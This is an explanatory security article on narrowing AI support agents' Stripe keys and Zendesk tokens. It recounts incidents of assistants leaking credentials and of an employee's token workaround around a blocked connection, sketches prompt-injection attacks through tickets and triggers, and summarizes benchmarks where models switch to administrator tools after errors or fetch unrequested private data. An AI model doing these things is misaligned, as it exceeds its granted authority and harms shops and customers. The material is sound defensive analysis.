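In the first case, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file that held the one access token it needed, along with production passwords and credentials for the human resources and business intelligence systems. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it collected all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials. The assistant had permission to read everything it read, and the mistake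 was to store the token it needed in the same file as other secrets.

In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the approved MCP connection appeared to block them. According to the article, the employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The article's headline and summary make this sound like an agent breaking out of its restrictions, but the company had restricted one connection and left the employee free to create another with wider access. A shop that carefully narrows its agent's helpdesk token has the same problem if any employee can issue a new one.

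NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next. If that is typical, the story of the refund agent is less plausible, because the agent would have had to apply what it learned from one customer to hundreds of others.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Cause | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Theft | Google |
| Meta's support assistant | Persuasion, with a missing check behind it | Meta, in official filings |
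| Out-of-policy refunds | Persuasion at first, then probably error | No named company |
| PocketOS | Error | The company's founder |
| Yue's inbox | Error | Yue |
| Amazon's Kiro | Error, by the agent or by whoever set up its role | Financial Times, disputed by Amazon |
| Credentials file | Error | NordLayer |
| Confluence token | An employee's workaround | NordLayer |

Prompt injection doesn't appear in the table, although nearly all of the laboratory attacks relied on it. The eight cases became known for different reasons, so we can't conclude from them that injection is rare in practice. A company may not recognize an injection, particularly if nobody keeps the text that the agent read. But the cases suggest that attackers have had easier options. For example, the people who took over Instagram accounts could simply make a request, without disguising an instruction.

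### Why quiet errors go unreported

Most of these failures were noticed because their effects were obvious. Instagram users were locked out of their accounts, and PocketOS's founder watched as the company lost its data. Even so, the Instagram takeovers took more than six weeks to discover, according to Meta's dates.

A wrong refund is hard to detect when the agent had permission to issue it. The customer has little reason to complain, and the payment record looks like any other. Customers do complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, so a shop that judges its agent by complaints will hear about wrong refusals but almost never about wrong refunds, and might even conclude that the agent should approve more of them.

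Meta's figures are public because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. A shop whose agent gives away the shop's own money generally doesn't have to report the loss, and it may well prefer not to tell customers that the agent can be talked into refunds.

A poll commissioned by Sinch, which sells customer communication services, offers some indirect support. Of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer service agent over governance failures. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, the figure rose to 81% among organizations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch says this is because these organizations see failures sooner. That would fit with many errors going unnoticed elsewhere, but these organizations may also run more agents and so have more to roll back. The leading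 reasons were exposure of customer data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%), and lack of auditability (16%). Lack of auditability matters most here because a company can't count an agent's mistakes if it can't reconstruct what the agent did.

The shop can learn more about its agent by having an employee compare a few refunds with their tickets. If 4 of the day's 40 refunds were outside policy and the employee checked 10 at random, they would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. They could recognize it if the ticket showed a missed deadline or an ineligible item, but probably not if the customer had lied about a broken lamp.

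## How finely can a payment processor limit an agent's key?

A shop can use a restricted key to block its agent from nearly everything in the shop's Stripe account. But it can't limit the key to refunds alone, and the key's permissions can't restrict refunds to a particular customer or amount. Stripe documents its permissions almost call by call, so the shop can work out how much unneeded access the agent still has.

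### Starting from no access

A new restricted key can do nothing, because Stripe sets every resource to None by default. Write permission includes Read, so a key that can issue refunds can also view past ones. All of Stripe's APIs accept restricted keys, and a program that already uses a secret key can switch to a restricted one without code changes by replacing the key's value. Stripe rejects any call that exceeds the key's permissions, with a message that identifies the missing permission.

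Stripe suggests searching a program's code for API calls to find out which permissions it needs. Another method is to run the program with broad permissions in a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves, and then remove the permissions that the request log shows it didn't use. Both methods suit a script like the nightly refund job better than an agent, whose code doesn't determine which calls it makes. A log of an agent's test runs shows only the calls it happened to make, including any it had no good reason to make. For an agent, it is safer to start with every permission set to None and add only what the job requires.

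### The shop's key, permission by permission

The shop's agent has to find a charge and refund it. Stripe's *Permissions reference*, written for developers of Stripe apps, groups both tasks under "Charges and Refunds". The write permission, charge_write, lets a program create, update and cancel refunds, but also create, update, capture and redact charges. Stripe has no separate permission for refunds.

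Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists the restricted-key permissions that API calls need. It omits the call that creates a refund (POST /v1/refunds), but puts the calls that update or cancel a refund under charge_write. Violet's *Stripe Scopes*, a guide to connecting a Stripe account to Violet's commerce software, also lists write access to charges as a requirement for processing refunds.

Permission to take payments doesn't include refunds. In their talk *Building security-first Stripe integrations*, Stripe security managers Kelly and Punjabi made a key that could write only PaymentIntents, the records Stripe uses to track a payment from start to finish. The key took a payment for a T-shirt, but Stripe wouldn't let it issue a refund. Kelly said a shop could either add refunds to that key or create a dedicated key just for refunds. But even the dedicated key could create and capture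 charges.

Capturing a charge means collecting money that the customer's bank has approved but the shop hasn't yet taken. An agent that captured a charge by mistake could bill someone for an order that hadn't shipped. Creating a charge requires a token that stands for a card. Anyone can make a token with the shop's publishable key, which Stripe considers safe to put in public web pages. So a thief with the agent's key could in principle test stolen card numbers by charging them through the shop's account, unless Stripe's fraud checks stopped the charges. The money would go to the shop, and the cardholders would complain to it.

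The narrowest key that does the job looks like this:

| Resource | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charges and Refunds | Write | The agent can't issue refunds with less |
| Customers | None | Write would let it delete customers or credit their balances |
| PaymentIntents | None | Write would let it create and confirm new payments |
| Coupons, promotion codes, credit notes | None | Write would let it reduce what customers pay |
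| Payouts | None | Write would let it create or cancel transfers to the shop's bank |
| Events | None | Read would show it changes of every type in the account |
| Webhooks | None | Write would let it have Stripe send event notices to an outside address |
| Everything else | None | The job doesn't require it |

This key works if the shop's own order records include the charge number. If the agent has to look up a customer by email address, it also needs Read permission on customers, which lets it look up every customer the shop has.

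Some of these permissions are broader than their names suggest. A shop might grant Write on customers so that its agent can correct a misspelled name, but the same permission lets the agent change a customer's credit balance, which Stripe applies to later invoices. An attacker who persuaded the agent to add credit wouldn't need a refund. Each event describes a change to an object in the account, so an agent with read access to events could probably learn customer details even with customers set to None. Permission to read the sources of balance transactions also grants read access to payouts, transfers and the account balance.

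### What the finished key still allows

The key now has a single permission, but it still applies to every charge in the account. Suppose the shop's $2,000 in daily refunds is 5% of its sales. The shop would then take in $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million over 30 days, and refund $60,000 of that. The agent's key could refund the remaining $1.14 million, and it does not include the shop's $100 limit.

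Stripe's *Create a refund* lists an optional reason field, which can be duplicate, fraudulent or requested by the customer. If the agent picks "fraudulent", Stripe adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. So an agent that misread a confused question about a charge could block a genuine customer from buying again.

The metadata field is more useful because the software that runs the agent can store the ticket number there, which lets an employee match each refund to its ticket later. This doesn't restrict the agent, though, because Stripe can't check whether the ticket exists or who wrote it.

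Refunds go back to the original card, and the refund call has no field for a different one. This limits theft more than any restriction on the key does. A thief could still refund their own order, but placing one requires a card and a delivery address, and both leave a record.

Konbini, which lets people pay at Japanese convenience stores, and PromptPay, a Thai payment system, are exceptions because they don't support refunds directly. The caller instead gives an email address for the customer, who receives instructions for getting the money. Whoever controls that address could probably claim the refund, so a shop that accepts these methods should take the address from its own records and never from a ticket. The caller can also refund from a customer's balance instead of a card payment.

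A mistaken refund is hard to reverse. According to Stripe's *List all refunds*, the API can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to act, which never happens with an ordinary card refund. Permission to cancel refunds therefore barely helps the agent correct errors, and any check on a refund has to happen before the agent issues it.

### Agent API keys and Stripe's MCP server

To create an agent API key, the shop chooses "Authorizing agent access to your account" when Stripe asks what the key is for. The key has the same permissions as any other restricted key, but Stripe automatically applies approval rules to it. Kelly pointed out in the talk that the default is a key for software the user has built. An employee in a hurry could easily accept it and give the agent a key without those rules.

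An agent can also connect to the MCP server through OAuth, using an employee's account. Stripe ends these sessions 14 days after the first login, even if the token is refreshed. Refunds from an unattended support agent therefore stop every two weeks until somebody logs in again. Most shops will probably prefer an agent API key for this kind of work, although it has the disadvantage of lasting until someone replaces it.

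OAuth makes more sense when an employee works alongside the agent. The employee can give it different permissions in each environment, such as write access in a sandbox and read access in the live account. An administrator can turn off MCP access for the whole team, separately for live and test environments, or revoke one person's sessions. But revoking a session affects only the account and environment the administrator is viewing, so revoking one while viewing a sandbox could leave the agent's live access in place.

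Once connected, the agent makes nearly all its changes through the general write tool, stripe_api_write, so the tool's name reveals little about what a call does. If an employee approves a $48 refund and tells the MCP client not to ask about this tool again, the employee has also approved coupons, subscription cancellations and anything else the agent's credential allows. A refund and a coupon also look identical in logs that record only tool names.

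When an agent connects through an employee's account, Stripe requires a person to confirm some actions, depending on both the tool and the action. Refunds require confirmation, but the server's list of methods doesn't mark coupons as requiring it. An agent connected this way could therefore create the $50,000 coupon from the General Analysis attack without confirmation, unless the shop had its own approval rule for coupons.

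The shop's key allows creating and capturing charges, but the server's supported methods don't, though they do include reading charges and creating refunds. An agent that can reach Stripe only through the server therefore can't create or capture charges. Someone who stole the key could, because it also works directly with Stripe's API.

Stripe's MCP server was due to start rejecting secret keys and untagged restricted keys in December 2026, returning a 401 error and prompting the client to log in through OAuth. On November 20, Stripe's documentation still described this as a future change. A shop can check whether it has taken effect by trying to connect with an untagged sandbox key. The change covers only the MCP server, so an agent whose software calls the API directly can still use an unrestricted secret key.

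### Separate keys, allowed addresses and rotation

Stripe recommends a separate key for each service or use. In Kelly and Punjabi's example, an online store's checkout can write PaymentIntents and read customers, while its reporting software can only read reports. For the household goods shop, the biggest benefit would be that if the agent started issuing strange refunds, an employee could cancel its key at once without stopping the checkout.

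Separate keys also make it clearer who did what. If the agent and the warehouse script share a key, the request log doesn't show which of them issued a refund. Giving the agent one key for lookups and another for refunds protects against theft if the keys are stored separately, but an agent that can use both is as easy to trick as an agent with a single key for both.

A shop can also limit where a key works. Kelly and Punjabi advised customers to list their servers' IP addresses, so that Stripe would reject a stolen key used anywhere else. Stripe has since replaced these lists with access policies. A policy can still list addresses, but it can instead allow certain countries or networks and block sources such as Tor, which hides where a request comes from. Stripe notifies the shop when a policy blocks a request.

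Allowing a whole network is much weaker than allowing fixed addresses, so fixed addresses are better where the shop has them. If the shop allows Amazon's United States network because its agent runs there, a thief who has the key can rent a server on that network and use it. If an outside company hosts the agent, the policy has to allow that company's servers, which may also run agents for other businesses. Deleting a policy is risky because every key that used it will then work from anywhere.

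Rotating a key means issuing a new one and retiring the old one. Stripe can keep both working for up to seven days so the shop has time to switch. If the shop rotated its key every 30 days and used the full seven days each time, a key stolen on its first day would work for up to 37 days. If the shop learns that a key was stolen, it should expire that key immediately, even if this interrupts refunds.

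Kelly and Punjabi recommend practicing key rotation regularly, because people who have never rotated a key hesitate when they need to do it quickly. In their demonstration, they copied a restricted key, gave the new key to the store's software and, before canceling the old key, checked its log. The log showed that a forgotten reporting job still used the old key, so canceling it right away would have broken the reports.

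Stripe also removes some unused permissions automatically. If a key goes more than 180 days without creating a transfer or payout, or changing where payouts go, Stripe may block it from making payouts and transfers until someone restores its access. This doesn't apply to refunds, so a forgotten key with refund permission can still issue refunds.

Restricting a key to allowed IP addresses and rotating it help only against theft. When a ticket misleads the agent or the agent makes a mistake, the call still comes from an allowed address with a current key.

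### Refused requests as an alarm

A restricted key can also make theft easier to detect. Punjabi explained that a thief usually doesn't know what a stolen key can do, and tries one call after another to find out. Each call beyond the key's permissions returns a 403 error, the standard code for a refused request, and leaves a record in the shop's log. A thief with an unrestricted secret key leaves no such errors in the log because every call succeeds.

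The same errors can reveal an agent that has gone wrong. With the key in the table, the shop's agent should only read charges and create refunds. If it tries to create a coupon or look up payouts, an employee should read the ticket it was working on to find out why. The shop should expect some false alarms, because an agent that improvises will produce more refused calls than a fixed script.

Somebody has to look for this warning. Stripe sends a notice when an access policy blocks a request, but Kelly and Punjabi found the refused refund by opening the log, so a shop would be wise to set up its own alert for 403 errors. The method also misses any wrong call that the key's permissions allow. An injected instruction to refund three unrelated orders, for example, would produce three ordinary successful requests. A patient thief could avoid most errors by trying refunds first, and the messages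 that tell developers which permission is missing would also help a thief.

### How other processors divide permissions

Stripe combines refunds with charges, but Cash App, a payment service that merchants can accept at checkout, lists a separate refund scope, REFUNDS_WRITE, in *Create refund*. A shop could apparently let an agent issue refunds there without letting it create charges. The agent still has to specify a payment, but the scope has no listed limit on amount or customer.

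Cash App's *Scopes* also lists API_KEYS_WRITE, which lets a key create other keys. An agent with this scope might be able to create a more powerful key for itself, which would defeat the purpose of restricting the first one.

Clover, another payment processor, divides permissions for charges more finely than Stripe does. According to Clover's *Ecommerce app permissions*, an app needs one permission to create a charge but three to capture one. Merchants grant these permissions when they install the app. Square describes a similar arrangement, as does Mollie's *Permissions*, in which the app requests permissions through OAuth and the merchant is asked to grant them. A shop that writes its own agent can request only a few permissions, but a shop that buys one depends on the vendor to do so. Clover, Square and Mollie all separate read permissions from write permissions in at least some areas.

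Permission names can still mislead. Square lists BANK_ACCOUNTS_READ as the permission for viewing a merchant's linked bank accounts, but also for disabling one. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but if it's accurate, an agent with a supposedly read-only token could disable the shop's bank account. It's worth testing a permission in a test account before relying on its name.

Cash App's separate refund scope comes closest to what the shop's agent needs, but it limits only the kind of operation. Cash App says it doesn't limit how often a program can call its refund endpoint, so an agent with that scope could issue refunds as fast as its software could send requests.

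## How finely can a helpdesk limit an agent's token?

Zendesk restricts a token through its scopes and the role of the user it acts for. Together, these can stop the shop's agent from deleting tickets or resetting passwords. But they can't restrict the agent to the customer it is currently helping, and an agent that can only edit tickets may still trigger other software that has wider authority.

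### Why API tokens suit agents badly

The simplest way to connect software to Zendesk has been an API token, which the software sends with each request along with a user's email address. As Zendesk's *Understanding the differences between API tokens and OAuth access tokens* explains, the token doesn't belong to any user. Each request has all the permissions of the user whose address it includes, and the token has no scopes to narrow them.

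If the shop creates a Zendesk user with few permissions for its agent, and the agent's software sends that user's email address with the token, the agent's calls have that user's limits. But someone who steals the token can send an administrator's address, which is often easy to guess, and get that administrator's permissions. Zendesk (2026) gives this as one reason for removing API tokens. The tokens also never expire while they are in use, and replacing one means updating every integration by hand.

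Zendesk is removing these tokens in three stages. On July 28, 2026, it began deactivating any token that goes unused for 30 days and stopped letting newly opened accounts use tokens. From October 27, 2026, no account can create a new one. On April 30, 2027, every remaining token stops working.

The first stage won't stop a thief, who can keep a stolen token active by using it every few days. But Zendesk now also provides a usage report covering up to seven days, which shows each request's IP address and the user whose email address was sent with it. If the report shows that the agent's token has acted as an administrator, either someone has stolen the token or the agent's software is misconfigured.

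Some tools for connecting AI agents to Zendesk still use these tokens. The setup instructions for *zd mcp server*, a package that lets AI applications call Zendesk, start with creating one. Redpanda's *Zendesk Managed MCP Server* (2026) describes a similar connector that accepts either an API token or OAuth. A shop that picks the token gets the broader credential and will have to redo the setup before the deadline.

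### What an OAuth token allows

An OAuth token belongs to one user, and a request succeeds only if both the token's scopes and that user's role permit it. If the token has tickets:write but the user's role doesn't allow deleting tickets, the agent can't delete one.

The easiest mistake is to request a token without specifying any scopes, which produces one that can read and write everything, according to Zendesk's *Migrating from API tokens to OAuth access tokens*. Misspelling a scope is much safer, because Zendesk issues the token but rejects every call made with it. In *Zendesk OAuth Scopes for Salto*, a guide to connecting Salto's software, Davidovich tells customers to leave the scopes field empty so that Salto has full access. That may suit a tool that manages a whole Zendesk account, but an AI support agent doesn't need it.

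In August 2026, Zendesk (2026) added a setting called allowed scopes that lets administrators guard against this. It limits the scopes that an OAuth client, which is an application's registration with Zendesk, can request. If the agent's software asks for anything more, Zendesk returns an error and issues no token. The setting is optional, and older clients have no such limit until an administrator adds one.

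A shop that buys its agent has less control over the token's scopes. Zendesk forbids outside vendors' apps and bots from using a customer's own API token or OAuth client, so a vendor would normally use a global client, which works across many Zendesk accounts. According to *Set up a global OAuth client*, Zendesk sets the allowed scopes on a global client based on what the vendor says the app needs. The shop can still restrict the role of the user who approves the connection.

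### Whose role the token carries

An application can get a token in two main ways. In the authorization code flow, a person goes through the usual login and approval, and the application gets a token to act on that person's behalf. In the client credentials flow, the application presents its client secret and gets a token without anyone logging in.

Zendesk recommends the client credentials flow for background jobs, so it seems to suit an unattended agent, but the token acts for the user associated with the client. Zendesk's *OAuth Clients* describes that user as the administrator who created the client. The shop's agent could therefore have an administrator's role, limited only by the token's scopes. Zendesk advises giving this user only the permissions the integration needs, but that advice is awkward to follow because only an administrator or someone with permission to manage the account's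 APIs can create a client.

The shop can avoid the problem by using the authorization code flow. An administrator creates the client. Someone then logs in once as a user created just for the agent, with a restricted role, and approves the connection. The software receives a short-lived access token and a refresh token, and later exchanges the refresh token for a new pair. An agent that runs every day can keep doing this indefinitely, unlike one that logs in to Stripe's MCP server. Because the agent has its own user, the ticket history also shows which replies it wrote.

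Another option might be to create the client from an administrator account and then demote that account. Zendesk's *Creating and using OAuth tokens with the API* confirms that a token loses permissions when its user's role does. But it doesn't cover whether a demoted user's client can still obtain new tokens, so a shop should test that before relying on this approach.

How long tokens last depends on the age of the client. Zendesk's *OAuth Tokens for Grant Types* gives these limits:

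| Token | Default lifetime | Range the software can request |
|---|---|---|
| Access token, client created on or after April 30, 2026 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes to 2 days |
| Access token, older client | No expiry | 5 minutes to 2 days |
| Refresh token | 30 days | 7 to 90 days |

A shop with an older client should create a new one or have its software request an expiry for each token. Even if access tokens expire quickly, a thief who also takes the refresh token and the client's secret can keep getting new ones. In the client credentials flow, the secret alone is enough. GitLab's *OAuth Clients*, a handbook page on using Zendesk, recommends revoking each token once the work is finished.

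### The shop's token, scope by scope

The agent needs `tickets:read` to read the lamp complaint, and that scope also covers conversation history, tags and the record of changes to each ticket. If the agent must view a photo of the broken lamp, it may also need `ticket_attachments:read`.

The agent needs the tickets:write scope to reply to a ticket. Zendesk has no narrower scope for a reply from the shop, and tickets:write also allows the agent to merge tickets, mark them as spam and permanently delete them. Merging two customers' tickets could show one customer's messages to the other. According to GitLab's *Marking tickets as spam in Zendesk*, marking a ticket as spam suspends the customer, who then can't submit any more tickets. An agent could do this to a real customer by mistaking an angry complaint for spam. An attacker could also put an instruction in a ticket to delete that ticket,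 which would make the attack much harder to investigate.

The shop can avoid granting the agent users:read, a scope that covers the profiles of every customer and employee, including their roles and active sessions. The agent might otherwise need it because a ticket identifies the customer by a number, and the shop may need an email address to find the order. The shop's own software can instead store the order number in the ticket's external ID field, which Zendesk provides for linking tickets to outside records.

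A shop that grants users:write so that the agent can correct a misspelled name also lets it reset passwords, end sessions, add and verify identities such as email addresses, and manage custom roles. A small part of this power in Meta's support assistant was enough for strangers to take over Instagram accounts.

The agent also doesn't need side_conversations:write, which would let it contact people outside the ticket by email, Slack or Microsoft Teams. If the client's allowed scopes are set to tickets:read and tickets:write, its software can't obtain these other permissions by accident.

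### What a custom role can remove

Zendesk's Enterprise plans let a company define its own roles for support staff. A custom role for the agent's user can remove much of what tickets:write allows beyond replying. It can also block changes to customers and rules if someone later gives the agent a broader token.

| What the agent might do | Scope that allows it | Role setting that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
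| Delete a ticket | tickets:write | Ticket deletion and access to deleted tickets off |
| Merge two customers' tickets | tickets:write | Merging off |
| Mark a ticket as spam | tickets:write | Ticket deletion off |
| Change the shop's ticket forms | tickets:write | Managing ticket forms off |
| Reset a customer's password | users:write | Customer profiles view-only |
| Create a trigger or webhook | triggers:write or webhooks:write | Managing triggers, and channels and extensions, off |
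| Send a public reply | tickets:write | Private comments only |
| Read other customers' tickets | tickets:read | Assigned tickets only |

Every profile setting above view-only also lets the user assume a customer's profile, which can reveal tickets that the role otherwise hides. Limiting which tickets the agent can see doesn't stop it from editing customers, because according to Zendesk's *Custom Roles*, the role controls separately whether a user can create or edit customers through the API.

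The role should also exclude access to suspended tickets, which are incoming emails that Zendesk has held for review. An agent with that access could release a message that a filter had stopped, or delete anything in the queue even with ticket deletion turned off.

On smaller Zendesk plans, the shop can't define a custom role. A single setting controls whether all support staff can delete tickets, so the shop can't stop its AI agent from deleting them without also stopping its human support workers.

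The restrictions in the last two rows of the table are harder to adopt, because they limit things the agent has to do. If the agent can write only private comments, it can draft a reply as an internal note, but a person has to post it. At 400 tickets a day, posting replies by hand removes much of the reason for having an agent.

Limiting the agent to its assigned tickets would help a shop whose agent received only refund requests. This shop's agent handles everything, so every ticket is assigned to it at some point. The shop could still reduce the agent's access by having other software reassign each ticket to a human team once the agent has solved it. If tickets stayed with the agent for two days on average, its token would expose about 800 at a time, instead of the 146,000 that build up over a year. Copying the agent's user on other tickets would undermine this limit, because the list that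 Zendesk returns to a restricted user also includes up to 10,000 tickets where that user is copied or is a follower.

Even then, the agent could read 799 tickets unrelated to the lamp. No scope or role setting limits the agent to the tickets of whichever customer it is currently helping.

### How a helpdesk token can leak data on its own

Zendesk's *Suspended Tickets* explains that an email from a customer normally becomes a new ticket or a comment on an existing one. Anyone who knows the support address can therefore put text in front of the agent. Tickets also contain secrets, and the Salesloft Drift thieves knew this. A public reply leaves the company as soon as the agent posts it.

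A token that can read and answer tickets gives an agent all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker could open a ticket containing an instruction to include another customer's address in the reply, and an agent that followed it would send the address to the attacker.

Zendesk emails the people copied on a ticket when someone updates it, and its API lets software add customers to that list when editing a ticket. If an injected instruction caused the agent to add an attacker to someone else's ticket, the attacker would keep receiving updates after the agent's token expired.

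A shop can reduce what could leak by permanently removing card numbers and passwords from tickets, which Zendesk calls redaction. A person or a separate program should do this, because an agent with permission to redact could erase evidence of an attack. Zendesk also sells an add-on that hides customers' personal information from chosen roles, though it may not hide a password a customer typed into a message.

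### Triggers and webhooks that act later

Companies automate much of their helpdesk work with triggers, rules that run when someone creates or changes a ticket. A trigger can change the ticket or call a webhook, which sends a message to another program. The agent's token doesn't limit what that program does.

Suppose the shop has a trigger that notifies a refund program when a ticket is tagged "refund_approved", and the program has its own Stripe key. The shop meant the tag for human support workers, but an agent with tickets:write can also add it, and so cause refunds without having a Stripe key. If the program uses an ordinary restricted key, Stripe's default approval rules for agent API keys don't apply. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the refund program in the role of Hardy's compiler.

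Even if the agent's role doesn't allow tag editing, Zendesk still lets its user set custom fields, and a trigger can respond to those as well. It is safer for the refund program to check who made the change and refuse requests from the agent's user. Before connecting an agent, the shop should list every trigger the agent's user could set off and the credential each one leads to.

An agent that can create triggers and webhooks is even more dangerous. It could set up a rule that sends a copy of every new ticket to an outside server. Revoking the agent's token wouldn't remove the rule, so someone would have to find and delete it.

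Some older webhooks call back into Zendesk with an API token, often to update the ticket that triggered them. If the token is paired with an administrator's address, a small change by a restricted agent can trigger a call with an administrator's permissions. These webhooks will stop working when Zendesk turns off API tokens in April 2027. Zendesk has promised OAuth support for webhooks before then but hasn't given a date.

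In the meantime, Zendesk suggests replacing many of them with action flows, which are sequences of steps that start when a chosen event occurs. Their built-in steps can create and update tickets, users and organizations without a token, so the agent's scopes don't restrict a flow that the agent sets off.

Action flows can also reach other companies' software through MCP. In Zendesk's example, a flow uses a connection that an administrator set up to fetch data from a customer records system each time it runs. Zendesk also plans to offer these outside tools to AI agents directly. An administrator who adds a connection may therefore increase what an agent can do without changing its token.

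### Does the agent act for the shop or the customer?

With an ordinary Zendesk token, the agent acts as a member of the shop's staff. Most other helpdesks seem to work the same way. Intercom's *Delete a ticket* API call requires a token and a ticket number but doesn't identify a customer, so an agent using the token apparently acts for the business. The call also deletes the ticket's replies and any uploaded files, and Intercom can't undo the deletion.

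Freshdesk, another helpdesk, also has roles for support staff. Wedosoft's Freshdesk guide, *Creating a custom role*, describes a role that can answer tickets and edit their properties but can't create, delete or merge them. That is close to what the shop's agent needs. But staff can view tickets whatever their role permissions, so the shop would have to limit reading in some other way.

Zammad has built-in roles for administrators, support workers and customers. An AI agent that logged in with the customer role would presumably act as one particular customer, so the shop would need a separate login for each person the agent helped.

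According to Zendesk's *Making API requests on behalf of end users*, an administrator can get a token with the impersonate scope and use it to act for any verified customer by naming that customer in the request. The software could use this token with Zendesk's Requests API, which shows tickets as customers see them, without internal notes. A lookup made for the lamp's buyer should then return only tickets that the buyer is allowed to see.

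Impersonating a customer is safe only if the model can't choose the name in the request. The token works for every customer, so a planted instruction could otherwise make the agent name someone else. The shop's own software would have to take the name from the ticket and keep the token away from the model. Impersonation also suits reading better than replying, because Zendesk records each change as the customer's own, and a reply would appear to come from the person who asked for help.

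## Can permission be narrowed to the task at hand?

A Stripe key can allow refunds and a Zendesk token can allow replies, but the lamp ticket requires only permission to refund $48 on one charge for that ticket. Permission for a single operation with these details fixed is called task-scoped authorization. The two platforms' keys and scopes can't set permissions this narrow, so the shop has to rely on the model not to exceed the task or on software that checks each call.

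More detailed scopes wouldn't solve the problem. Auth0 concedes that there would be too many. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that some amounts aren't known until the agent starts work, such as a quarter of the user's bank balance. An extension to OAuth lets a permission carry exact values, but then the user has to approve every call.

### Do models restrain themselves?

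None of this would matter much if agents reliably used only the authority each task needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, such as an administrator's override. Any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to a narrow tool returns a temporary error, such as a busy server, and the second call works. A model fails if it uses a broad tool within five turns while it still has an untried narrow one.

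Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%.

The models chose broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enroll a student in a biology course. The enrollment tool returned an error that asked for a retry, and the model switched to an administrator's tool that skipped the enrollment checks. A support agent with permission to create coupons might similarly issue one if its refund tool timed out. Every narrow tool in the test fails on first use, so the overall rates reflect behavior during an outage more than during normal operation.

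Ordinary safety training didn't fix needlessly broad tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cut its score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of needlessly broad tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell only slightly. Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

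Training on the choice of tools itself worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests. The training tasks had the same design as the benchmark, including the errors, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. Even at 27%, the agent would fail too often for a shop to rely on it.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, in which agents look up private data that nobody asked for. A user who asks a banking agent for a balance needs one lookup, but the agent may also fetch past transactions and card details. The paper's benchmark, OverAct, has 720 requests in eight areas, with six tools in each area. Annotators marked the smallest set of tools that would answer the literal request, and a program compared that set with the tools the model called.

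All seven models called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The wording of the request mattered most. Models called almost exactly the tools needed for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many as needed for vague ones. This is a problem for support agents because customers often write vague tickets. Human judges considered 71% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted, and 64% when the request was vague.

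Zhang and colleagues also tried several instructions. Telling models to restate the user's intent before acting did not reduce unnecessary tool calls. Telling them to ask about anything unclear nearly eliminated those calls, but the models called only 74% of the tools they needed, partly because asking a question earned no credit in the test. Giving models a list of exactly the right tools worked best, and they made 95% of the necessary calls and almost no others. But when the list included spare tools, the models used those too, roughly in proportion to how many were listed.

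Having models justify each planned call and drop the ones they couldn't justify reduced the average on the less precise requests from 2.28 times the necessary tools to 1.68. Asking only for justifications raised it to 2.42, apparently because models treated a stated reason as permission.

A model's restraint therefore depends on how a customer words a ticket and whether a server is busy, and the shop controls neither. An exact list of permissions works much better, but somebody has to work out which ones each task needs.

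### Is there always a smallest set of permissions?

MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) tries to compute such a list. Xu (2026) explains in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that MiniScope first works out which OAuth scopes include others, using the scopes of ten applications. It then gives each scope a weight, solves an optimization problem to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve the result.

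The user has to trust both the costs and the plan. If a planted instruction has already changed the plan, the smallest set of permissions needed to carry it out will include whatever the attacker needs. That set also consists of ordinary scopes, so for the lamp it would still cover every ticket and every charge.

A further difficulty, Xu points out, is that a task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. He treats a set of permissions as the list of operations it allows. One set is smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first does and more. A set is minimal if it is enough for the task and no smaller set is. Two sets can both be minimal, because each may allow something the other doesn't.

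Suppose the shop's agent could find the lamp's charge by searching either Stripe's customer records or the shop's own order database. Each search needs a different permission, and each permission exposes data that the other doesn't. Neither permission is strictly narrower, so the shop has to decide which data it would rather expose.

A program can read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two minimal permissions. One allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something. The other allows 565 operations across many more services, but only 61 of them change anything. Which permission is narrower depends on whether the owner is more worried about how much the program can reach or how much damage it can do.

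Xu generated tasks from the structure of the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business software, had more than one minimal set of permissions, compared with about 3% for Google. Because the tasks were generated from the tables, these figures don't show how often working agents face the problem.

A simple scale of privilege can hide differences in how much each permission allows. Microsoft gives the same level to two permissions that each manage a certain kind of access grant, although one reaches 355 operations and the other 11. Xu also asked six models to choose from mixtures of minimal and larger permission sets, and they picked a minimal one 99% of the time. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.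 ToolPrivBench can't detect such choices, because its designers discarded any scenario in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

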